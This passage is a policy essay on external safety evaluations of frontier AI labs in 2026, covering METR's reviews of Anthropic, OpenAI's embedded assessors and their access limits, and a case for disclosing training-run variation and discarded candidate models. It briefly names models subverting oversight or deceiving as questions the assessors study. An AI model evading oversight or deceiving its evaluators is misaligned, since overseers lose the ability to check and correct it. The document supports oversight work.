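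This was an improvement on METR's earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though it made no redactions. Deeper access led to more secrecy in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered.

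In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarises their work using OpenAI's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and details from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Main question | Access or output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert oversight, and would their reasoning reveal it? | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records of training changes |
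| METR | What misbehaviour arose in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture problems such as deception? | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals show during training? | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

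The limits are considerable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give the same access as an employee has, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that.

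Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessments were very narrow in scope and that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

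Any such standard should cover variation between training runs. METR can follow how misbehaviour develops during OpenAI's largest run, but it can't tell from a single run how different the next one would be. To judge that, evaluators need the results of every run of the training recipe at each model size, including those the developer stopped or discarded, and a record of which runs shared a pretrained model. They also need the forecasts the developer made beforehand and a list of what changed between runs.

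Evaluators should also know how many candidate models the developer tried. Training new models until one passes the evaluation makes a bad release more likely, and an evaluator who sees only the model that passed can't tell whether this happened.

Developers may be reluctant to share training records, and Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment removed information that could help other AI developers. But developers could redact their training methods and still publish the number of runs, the spread of misbehaviour rates across those runs and the number of discarded candidates, because these figures reveal little about how to build a stronger model.
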